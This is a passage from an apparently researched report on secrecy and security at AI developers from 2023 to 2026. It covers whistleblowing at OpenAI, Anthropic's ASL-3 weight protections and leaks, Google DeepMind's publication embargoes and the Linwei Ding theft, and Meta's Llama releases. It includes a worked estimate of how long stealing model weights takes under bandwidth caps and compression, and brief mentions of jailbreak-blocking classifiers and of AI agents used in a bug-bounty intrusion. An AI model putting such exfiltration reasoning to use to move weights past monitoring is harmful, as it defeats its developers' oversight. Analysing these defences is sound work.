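OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, but the threat could still work because employees deciding whether to sign could not know that the company would never carry it out. Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Nobody can say how many who signed would otherwise have spoken out, since the agreement stopped them from saying so.

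### The "right to warn" letter

In early June 2024, the week of Aschenbrenner's interview, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked there. Transformer reported that many of the group feared retaliation.

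The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them enough. Those laws mainly cover people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. An employee who thought a company was testing a dangerous model carelessly might therefore have no illegal act to report.

They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
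- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- They would let current and former employees discuss risks openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The first three let a company keep its methods secret. The fourth demands more, because it would sometimes protect an employee who published confidential material. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid revealing more than necessary, but wanted them to be able to go public until a proper reporting process existed. A company could reasonably object that the employee would be judging both how serious the risk was and whether the other channels had failed. The signatories answered that the company could remove most of this difficulty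 by creating a channel people trusted.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline for staff. It did not adopt the four principles as a set, but by then it had conceded the most concrete demand, on non-disparagement.

### Security measures in 2024

On 3 May 2024 OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which proposed six measures for protecting AI systems. One was to keep model weights encrypted until they reach the processors that run them, so that someone who copies a storage disk gets nothing usable. The others were isolated networks, better physical and operational security for data centres, audits designed for AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and continued research with overlapping layers of protection. Some of the technology did not yet exist, and much of the proposal was a research agenda for the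 whole industry, so it is poor evidence of how well OpenAI was protecting itself.

In a second post, in June, OpenAI described controls that it said were already in place. By its account, employees needed approval from more than one person to access storage containing model weights, and the access expired after a set time. Requiring more than one approver is a form of two-party authorization, and RAND had recommended such controls for weights about a week earlier.

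The company also brought in people with security experience. In June 2024 Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and the US military's Cyber Command, joined its board and its new Safety and Security Committee. Dane Stuckey became chief information security officer in October. OpenAI told Reuters in 2026 that it has a strong approach to security under Stuckey and now reviews its internal tools regularly. Three people familiar with its practices said it had not reviewed them regularly before.

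Complaints continued after these appointments. In September 2026 employees told the New York Times that executives had ignored warnings about how the company monitored new models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI said it took such concerns seriously but needed to move faster.

### Closed to the public, open among colleagues

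By mid-2024, OpenAI had become secretive towards the public. That June, a San Francisco Standard reporter asked the men watching the doors of its unmarked office who worked inside (*The weird vibe at OpenAI's office, where secret security guards roam*). Two said they did not know, and one, who wore an earpiece, claimed to be from building maintenance.

OpenAI was much slower to keep information from its own employees. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that it had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and that they feared a determined intruder could find it there. Anyone with access to the main code repository could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work and keeps much of its most sensitive code elsewhere.

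Executives told the whole staff about the break-in in April 2023. OpenAI was relying on its employees' discretion, and the news took about fifteen months to reach the press. But discretion does not stop an intruder who can read what employees read, or an employee who is secretly working for someone else.

OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers by hiding its methods from the public, but this did not slow its engineers down. Hiding methods from colleagues would have been harder. Sutskever told Vincent that GPT-4 "took pretty much all of OpenAI working together for a very long time", and a company that works this way cannot easily confine each person to one part of a project. Reuters also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to keep a relatively open research culture because it attracted staff and helped produce new ideas. OpenAI also could not simply exclude people from countries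 it worried about, because American and Californian law forbids it to reject workers over their nationality. Knight told the Times that the company needed the best minds despite the risk. Reports that OpenAI was using "information tenting" to separate its researchers from one another's projects did not appear until 2025.

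## 2023–2026: Anthropic publishes safety research and guards its weights

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI had forecast in its Charter that it would keep sharing safety research but publish less about how to build capable models. Anthropic made this a rule, which it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023, the same month OpenAI declined to describe how it had built GPT-4.

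### Why publish one kind of research and not another

In that essay, Anthropic described capabilities research as work that makes models better at tasks in general, such as making training more efficient. It said it generally did not publish this work because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Safety research includes interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and tests of whether a training method makes models behave badly.

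If Anthropic publishes a way to tell when a model is deceiving its user, competitors can make their own models safer, and Anthropic loses little. Publishing a way to get the same performance from half the computing power would instead help competitors build stronger models, and every company in the field would have to hurry to keep up.

The argument for guarding weights is that a thief could run them without Anthropic's safeguards and monitoring, as the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains.

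The publication rule is hard to apply where safety research and methods overlap, and Anthropic decides for itself how to classify such work. In December 2022 it published a paper on constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticize and correct its own answers according to a written list of principles. The method makes a model less harmful, but it also cuts the cost of human feedback, which makes it useful to a competitor with no interest in safety.

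A company that cared only about profit would follow much the same rule, since safety papers improve its reputation and training methods are worth money. Anthropic's stated motive is therefore hard to test from outside. Its argument about racing is also incomplete, because withholding a training method does little to slow a race if the company keeps selling models that competitors feel they have to match.

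Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company also keeps methods from its own staff. In an interview with Patel in August 2023, he said that very few people knew all the ideas that let Anthropic get more out of its computing power, while a larger number knew one of them. He compared this compartmentalization to that of intelligence agencies and resistance cells. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that some algorithmic secrets were a few lines of code worth $100 million.

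If Amodei is right, Anthropic was keeping researchers from learning one another's secrets about two years before reports that OpenAI was doing so. This is consistent with Reuters' description of both companies' research cultures as relatively open if researchers could discuss most projects freely and only the most valuable tricks were off limits.

### How Anthropic protects the weights

In July 2023 Anthropic called for two-party authorization on every system that developers use to build, train, host or deploy frontier models. By May 2025 it said it had automated two-party authorization for access to model weights.

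An engineer who needs to move a model to new machines has no permanent access to the weights. To get temporary access, she identifies herself with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a colleague to approve the request. The access expires automatically. A hacker who has only her password cannot get in, and one who has also taken her key still needs the colleague's approval. The system is weaker if the two employees collude or if the colleague approves requests without reading them.

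Anthropic also uses allowlisting on employees' devices, which blocks every program that is not on an approved list. If an employee opens an infected attachment, the program inside it should not start. Ordinary antivirus software looks for programs known to be harmful, so it may miss a new one. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting stops less sophisticated malware.

An attacker could also try to insert a backdoor into Anthropic's code. For code that handles weights or security, the company requires extra reviews of some changes and a cryptographic signature that ties each change to its author. It uses Claude to help review routine changes so that engineers don't lose too much time.

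Most of these measures are standard at security-conscious companies. Anthropic describes its limits on outgoing data as more specific to AI, because model weights are so large that these limits make them harder to steal.

In a hypothetical theft, an intruder has already reached a model's weights, which take up two terabytes. The servers' normal connection can send 1.25 gigabytes a second, but the developer then caps all outgoing traffic at five megabytes a second. Customers' answers, which are mostly text, use four of those five megabytes.

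| What the thief can use | Speed | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| The normal connection, with no cap | 1.25 gigabytes a second | 27 minutes |
| The entire capped connection | 5 megabytes a second | 4.6 days |
| Only what customers leave unused | 1 megabyte a second | 23 days |
| A trickle small enough to avoid an alarm | 0.1 megabytes a second | 231 days |

A thief who takes the entire capped connection cuts off the customers, which somebody will notice within minutes. A more careful thief needs weeks or months, which gives the developer time to discover the break-in. The thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights. For example, storing each number in four bits instead of sixteen reduces 231 days to about 58, though the model loses some quality. The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building or stealing Amodei's few lines of code.

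In 2025, Anthropic called these limits "preliminary" and said it expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft of the weights very difficult. It added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

### What ASL-3 covers

These controls belong to ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, which dates from 2023, ties a model's safeguards to its capabilities. It requires ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

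Anthropic first applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require the level's safeguards, but it could not rule this out, and it wanted practice with them before it was sure to need them.

For the public product, ASL-3 adds classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related help. They mainly defend against universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. According to a footnote in Anthropic's policy, a model with released weights might be unable to pass the required tests, because users can remove its safeguards. The policy therefore comes close to ruling out an open-weight release of any model at this level.

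On security, Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls, to cover six routes of attack:

- employees' devices
- software and equipment from suppliers
- offices and the people in them
- cloud services
- the expansion of limited access into greater access
- the removal of data

Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic aims to protect its model weights from most attackers, including activists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets with generic methods. The standard does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

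Anthropic excludes powerful states from the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop because, it argues, the model would add little to the harm they could already do. For example, a government with its own weapons laboratories has little need for Claude's advice on weapons. This reasoning makes sense for weapons but not for the competition between AI developers, where even a powerful state would gain from stolen weights. ASL-3 also leaves out training methods, which Anthropic says it protects through its broader security programme.

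Outsiders have little evidence with which to check these claims. Anthropic says that outside auditors examined an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but it has not described what they found. Its security certifications cover ordinary business practice. Under its policy, Anthropic expected 5–10% of its staff to work on security, and it reported 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent roles". Anthropic also planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, which implies that some existed in May 2025.

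### The dispute over insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its commitment to protect model weights. The commitment now excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, who have or can request access to systems that process weights. It still covered "basic" insiders, who have no such access and cannot request it.

This exemption left the people best placed to steal the weights outside the standard. Anthropic still supervised them through two-party authorization, but it no longer promised that its controls would be strong enough to stop them. RAND's SL3 has no such exemption, so ASL-3 appears to be weaker than SL3 against insiders.

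In November 2025 a critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking even the narrower commitment. The policy promises protection against corporate spies, but Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its weights have to be there too. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the critic argued, a competent team with physical access to the machines could probably extract the weights. Google would have a motive, because it develops competing models.

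Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that ASL-3 protections apply in every cloud environment, but said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Another employee said the case was outside the policy because cloud company staff with authorized access count as insiders. The critic answered that almost any reader would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The employee disagreed, but acknowledged that he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorized to access the weights. He said he did not know why the policy instead referred to access to systems that process the weights, and that he would argue for a clarification.

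The wording matters because many people in a data centre can get near a machine without having permission to read its data. If they are not insiders, the promise to stop corporate spies covers them, and whether Anthropic keeps it depends on the hardware. One participant in the discussion pointed out that Amazon designed its servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that claim. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long history of defeating such protections. Anthropic had published a paper on the further measures that would be needed.

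Even the critic put the chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worthwhile within a year at only about 6%, and others thought that far too high for something that could send executives to prison. Nobody produced evidence of an attempt. His argument that the policy was badly worded, part of which Anthropic's employee conceded, is much stronger than his argument that the weights were in danger.

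Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. The earlier policy committed the company not to train or deploy a sufficiently dangerous model without adequate security. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved many of its security plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it grades its own progress. The goals include researching much stronger information security and keeping central records of its AI development, which could help reveal insider threats. Anthropic argued that a single company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security without government help. RAND had said much the same, so this may well be true, but outsiders can hold a company to a commitment more easily than to a goal.

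### What it publishes

Anthropic publishes its interpretability research and a system card for each major model. Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it has also published Risk Reports, which assess the dangers its models pose and how well its safeguards address them. It releases the system prompts of its Claude apps, which are the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message. It shares some unpublished material with outside evaluators such as METR, on agreed terms.

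Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, architectures, sizes or detailed training recipes. Withholding them cannot prevent distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude.

Some of the information Anthropic publishes could embarrass it or help its competitors. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic says that outside testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which it has since addressed. It has also published a paper explaining how to build its classifiers, so other developers can copy a safeguard it spent money on. But it also withholds safety findings that it thinks would help an attacker. The ASL-3 report, for example, omits the details of the weapons scenarios that the classifiers are meant to prevent.

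### The leaks of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has accidentally made internal material public several times. In February 2025 an early version of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, exposed its own source code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible in March 2026. One was a draft announcement of a powerful unreleased model, known internally as both Mythos and Capybara. The draft described the model as an unprecedented cybersecurity risk. Anthropic later announced a model called Mythos Preview, so the draft was evidently genuine.

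A few days after that exposure, on 31 March, the source code of Claude Code leaked again. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage. The archive held about 500,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 files. Within hours people had copied it across GitHub, which made recalling it impractical.

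Anthropic confirmed the leak to both outlets, attributed it to "human error, not a security breach", and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials had been exposed. A researcher at the security firm LayerX told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. The denial is not very reassuring, because if it is true, the normal safeguards failed to stop the release of half a million lines of private code.

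The leaked code was for the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and sets some of the limits on what it does. The leak did not include model weights, but Nolan notes that some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness rather than the model. The code also revealed dozens of unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working when its user is idle. According to Axios, it exposed internal data on model performance as well. Outside developers had already worked out much of how Claude Code operated, so the product plans were probably the bigger loss.

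In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos Preview with the help of a contractor's credentials, according to the news aggregator Up to Speed. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, but did not confirm the access in that statement. The reported access involved using the model, not copying its weights.

### The Cathedral intrusion

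In early October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. The Washington Post reported the intrusion on 26 October, after seeing Cathedral's draft report.

The researchers used AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to look for flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. According to the draft report, the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages in which employees discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for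 some customers and partners. The company said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' products. If so, the figure of "less than 12 hours" excludes those days. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* likewise describes several days of failed attempts before the agents succeeded.

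The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with accepted practice.

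Cathedral and Anthropic both had money at stake. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to companies and the US government, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) remarks that an alarming report is its best advertising. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The most useful opinion therefore comes from Alex Stamos, the head of security at another AI company, Cognition, who reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found something serious. He said that connecting outside software to internal systems is hard for every company, but that Anthropic could have handled it much better.

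An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that if a newly founded company could carry out this intrusion, China probably could too. That is a reasonable worry, although the intrusion doesn't show that either could have reached the weights. Cathedral got into ordinary business systems. Infobae argues that AI developers guard their models closely but pay salaries and send messages with the same tools as any other company.

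The accidental leaks and the Cathedral intrusion are consistent with Anthropic's claim that it guards its weights well, but they are a weak test of it, because none of the leaks involved the systems that hold weights and Cathedral's direct attack lasted only a few days. They are better evidence of how well Anthropic guards its methods, since Slack messages about advanced models are a likely place to find the ideas Amodei was trying to confine to a few people. It is unclear how much these messages revealed, and good compartmentalization would have kept the most valuable details out of them.

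In its filing for the share sale that October, Anthropic warned investors about state-backed hackers, people who might get jobs there under false identities, and employees who might be pressured into handing over data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list risks broadly in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But when Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025, it had excluded from the standard attacks by states that target the company specifically and by insiders working for them.

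## 2023–2026: Google DeepMind delays and blocks papers

Unlike Anthropic, Google made a habit of publishing its training methods. Its June 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

Earlier language models mostly read text one word at a time, which slowed training because each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer processes all the words at once during training. For each word, it computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the other words' keys and mixes their values in proportion to how well the keys match the query. In "the soup was too hot, so she left it to cool", the word "it" can therefore draw mostly on "soup". The researchers wrote this as Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the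 length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into proportions that add up to one. Engineers can spread these calculations across many processors, which lets them train much larger models.

OpenAI published its first GPT model a year later, and the T stands for "transformer". Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* points out that Google was late to profit from the transformer, its own invention.

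### The instruction of February 2023

Google's researchers published nearly 500 studies between 2019 and early 2023. DeepMind produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, Sifted reported, citing figures from the search start-up Zeta Alpha. No other large AI developer had published so much and then restricted publication so clearly. OpenAI had said as early as 2018 that it expected to publish less.

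In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told his staff to hold back papers until Google had had the chance to use their findings in products, according to a Washington Post report that Slashdot (2023) quoted. One reason was a fear that Google's papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which summarized the same report. Both accounts therefore rest on the Post's unnamed sources, who were familiar with the meeting. The report was specific about the speaker and month, which would have made it easy for Google to deny, but Fox Business asked Google for comment and printed no reply.

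In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, the research team that had produced much of this work. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, became head of the combined group (Alba and Love, 2023).

### What researchers told the Financial Times

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had further tightened its publication rules. It cited seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described a six-month embargo on publishing generative-AI papers that the company considered strategic. Researchers also needed several approvals before they could publish, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of the report. Managers blocked some papers altogether, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

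RAND cites estimates that better algorithms triple the value of computing power each year. At that rate, six months of progress multiplies it by √3, or about 1.7. If Google made all of that progress itself and its competitors learned of it only from papers, a six-month embargo would give Google an advantage equivalent to having about 70% more computing power. The real advantage must be much smaller, because competitors make their own discoveries and researchers who change jobs take ideas with them.

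The embargo also puts the researchers at a disadvantage, since another team may publish the same result first. One of the researchers told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer for a researcher".

The scientists also alleged that DeepMind held back results because they were embarrassing. According to Sherwood News, these included work showing that Google's models performed worse than others and research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily reported that managers worried the research on OpenAI's models would look hostile. A desire to protect its methods does not explain either decision. A paper showing that Gemini does worse than GPT-4 on some test would not help OpenAI train a better model, but it would help customers choose between them and help safety researchers know where to look for flaws.

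DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research outside the company. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company does not block papers about security vulnerabilities. ITdaily reported that DeepMind acknowledged a change of policy, but none of this coverage quotes the company confirming the six-month embargo or the suppression of unfavourable results.

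One researcher, Carlini (2025), had already complained under his own name in *Career Update*, which explained in March why he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years. He studies how attackers can exploit machine-learning systems, and he believes such research should be open by default. He said that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had kept publishing only by pushing papers through "regardless of what the rules say". He kept the details of his complaints private, so his account supports the general claim about approvals but not the embargo. He was also joining a competitor, although he praised his colleagues and immediate managers at Google and blamed only its leadership.

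### What Google still shares

Google lets outsiders run and modify Gemma, a family of models smaller than its flagship Gemini models, by publishing the weights. It keeps Gemini's weights private. Gemma 4 comes from the same research and training infrastructure as Gemini 3, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*.

DeepMind has also shared important scientific models. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its genetic sequence. DeepMind released its code in 2021, and more than two million researchers in 190 countries have used the model.

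DeepMind shared less of AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without working code. Scientists got a written outline of the algorithm and a free website, which at first limited them to ten predictions a day, barred commercial use and accepted only a fixed set of small molecules. More than a thousand people signed a letter protesting that researchers could not properly check the results or build on them, and that *Nature* had failed to enforce its own policy on code.

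DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so in November. Academics could apply for the weights, but companies could not use them. Google had a commercial reason for this restriction, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold 3 to design drugs. By November other developers, including the Chinese company Baidu, had built similar models from the published description, so withholding the code had delayed them by a few months at most.

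Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web in 2025 that it was hard to imagine Google releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Her worry is reasonable, but the dispute over AlphaFold 3 began almost a year before the Financial Times reported on those rules.

Google still publishes many of its safety findings. In September 2026 it initially withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers misuse, resistance to jailbreaks, independent testing and the risk of losing control of the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but often could not tell what the scores meant. He also noticed that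 Google varied which earlier Gemini model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead.

### How Google says it protects weights

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (3.1, April 2026) sets out how securely developers should store the weights of dangerous models. It uses the goals of RAND's security levels, but not RAND's lists of specific measures.

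| What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Give people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Give enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Manipulate people systematically in high-stakes settings | 2+ |
| Substantially speed up AI development | 3 |
| Fully automate any Google team working on AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 |

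Google devised Level 2+ by adding protection against insider threats and well-funded non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. The extra measures may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and staff who can respond to intrusions at any hour.

Google argues that the people who would benefit most from a model's advice on weapons are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal the model. For cyberattacks, it accepts that powerful states might want the weights, but thinks stronger security would sacrifice too much innovation. Anthropic made a similar distinction in ASL-3.

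The levels are recommendations for the whole industry, and Google allows itself exceptions. It may accept weaker security if other models with similar abilities are no better protected, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. A competitor with weak security could therefore give Google a reason to lower its own standard. Google says its security may often exceed the recommended levels, but outsiders cannot easily check this. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk judged the new version an improvement that still relied on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

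### The Linwei Ding case

The framework sets no security level for methods, the kind of information taken in the best-documented theft from Google. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. According to US prosecutors, he copied more than a thousand confidential files about the computers on which Google trains its models between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a single machine.

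Prosecutors said Ding pasted material from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. This helped him avoid immediate detection. Limits on outgoing data would not have slowed him much, because documents are much smaller than model weights.

While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese technology company and then founded another. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States while Ding was in China, which made it look as though Ding was at work.

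Google questioned Ding about uploads in December 2023, and he resigned later that month. Google said it quickly referred the case to law enforcement, which OpenAI had not done after its own break-in. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they raised this to seven counts and added seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026.

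To convict him of these thefts, the jury had to find that Google had taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, though those steps had not stopped him from taking the files.

Publication limits do little against this kind of theft. A review committee sees only the papers that researchers submit, and Google had no plan to publish its internal chip documents. An embargo is effective against competitors who read Google's papers legally. To stop an employee like Ding, a company has to limit which documents he can open and notice when he copies them. Google added protection against insiders to its framework three months after the verdict, though it did not mention the case in its list of changes.

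### Did the rules drive researchers away?

Figures published in August 2026 suggest that Google DeepMind has become less attractive to researchers. The British data company Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) explained in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Zeki used public information and excluded managers, interns and non-technical staff. The count may miss people who leave little trace online.

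In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve of these people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two for every one who left. Its share of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, partly because of growth elsewhere. If total hires had risen from 100 to 263 while DeepMind's stayed at 49, its share would have fallen by the same amount.

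Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules may have weakened DeepMind's appeal. DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. A former engineer told her that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

Employees gave several other reasons for the departures. Competitors offered large sums in cash, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic stood to get rich from their shares once those companies went public. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up.

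More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against an April 2026 agreement that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who also objected, resigned in June. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a 25-page proposal for safeguards that went to Hassabis and then to senior policy staff, who did not address it before Google signed the deal. The Axios article *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* cites anonymous sources who said the agreement often came up in exit interviews.

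Google denied that large numbers of people were leaving over the Pentagon contract. It said it had lost a smaller proportion of its AI staff in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and more than 90% of people offered AI jobs accepted them. Google's figures could be true even if Zeki is right, because the ratio of arrivals to departures also falls when a company hires fewer people.

Timing alone does not show that the publication rules caused the departures. DeepMind's ratio was still twelve to one in the quarter after Dean's instruction, and the tighter rules have since coincided with the merger, the race to improve Gemini and the competition for staff. Of the people who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which publishes how it builds its strongest models. Researchers who wanted to publish training methods had little to gain by moving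 to either company. Safety researchers had more reason to go to Anthropic, which had assured Carlini that he could publish, although he acknowledged that others might not get the same assurance.

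## 2023–2026: Meta releases Llama, then keeps its strongest models closed

In February 2023, the month Jeff Dean told Google's researchers to hold back papers, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models for outside researchers. *Runaway LLaMA* lists four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times larger, on most tests.

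### The leak

As with OPT-175B the year before, researchers had to apply for Llama's weights. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice reported that Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers. Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices, according to Fortune (2023).

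Meta was already sending copies of LLaMA to people outside the company, so recipients could pass the model on without anyone breaking into Meta. The application form controlled who received the model from Meta, but not what they did with it.

Within days, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Researchers at Stanford University used distillation to teach the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, training it on answers from an OpenAI model for less than $600.

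Meta dropped the application requirement in July 2023 and offered Llama 2 to businesses as well as researchers. It released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, in July 2024.

Meta said less about its training data as it opened its weights. The LLaMA paper listed each dataset and its share of the training data, including a collection of books called Books3. The Llama 2 paper mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. Eleven days before Meta released Llama 2, several authors sued the company for copyright infringement, citing the LLaMA paper's list. The suit gave Meta a legal reason to disclose less, though competition could also explain the change.

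### What the Llama licences allowed

| Release | Who could use the weights | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Approved applicants | Research only |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Nearly anyone, including businesses | Very large companies needed Meta's permission; nobody could use the model's outputs to improve other language models |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | The same | The same, plus a duty to credit Llama and use its name for derived models |
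| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | The same | Developers could train other models on its outputs if they put "Llama" in the new models' names |

"Very large" meant more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Meta also banned a list of uses, including weapons development.

Under the Llama 2 licence, a start-up could adapt the model into a medical chatbot and charge for it without paying Meta. But the start-up would break the licence if it used the chatbot's answers to train a different company's model.

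Meta called these models open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of the term, wrote in July 2023 that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted its use, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* recounts. The definition does not allow a licence to exclude particular people or purposes, and Llama 2's licence excluded some of both.

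The user limit made no difference to most developers, since only a handful of companies had 700 million users. But those companies were Meta's main competitors and the best able to use the model against it, so the limit let Meta deny them the model while giving it to almost everyone else. The critics were right that a license with this restriction was not open source.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness

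Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the strategy in a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which he published with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. He drew on his experience of building apps for Apple's phones, where Apple charged developers fees, set rules he considered arbitrary and blocked features Meta wanted to offer. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way.

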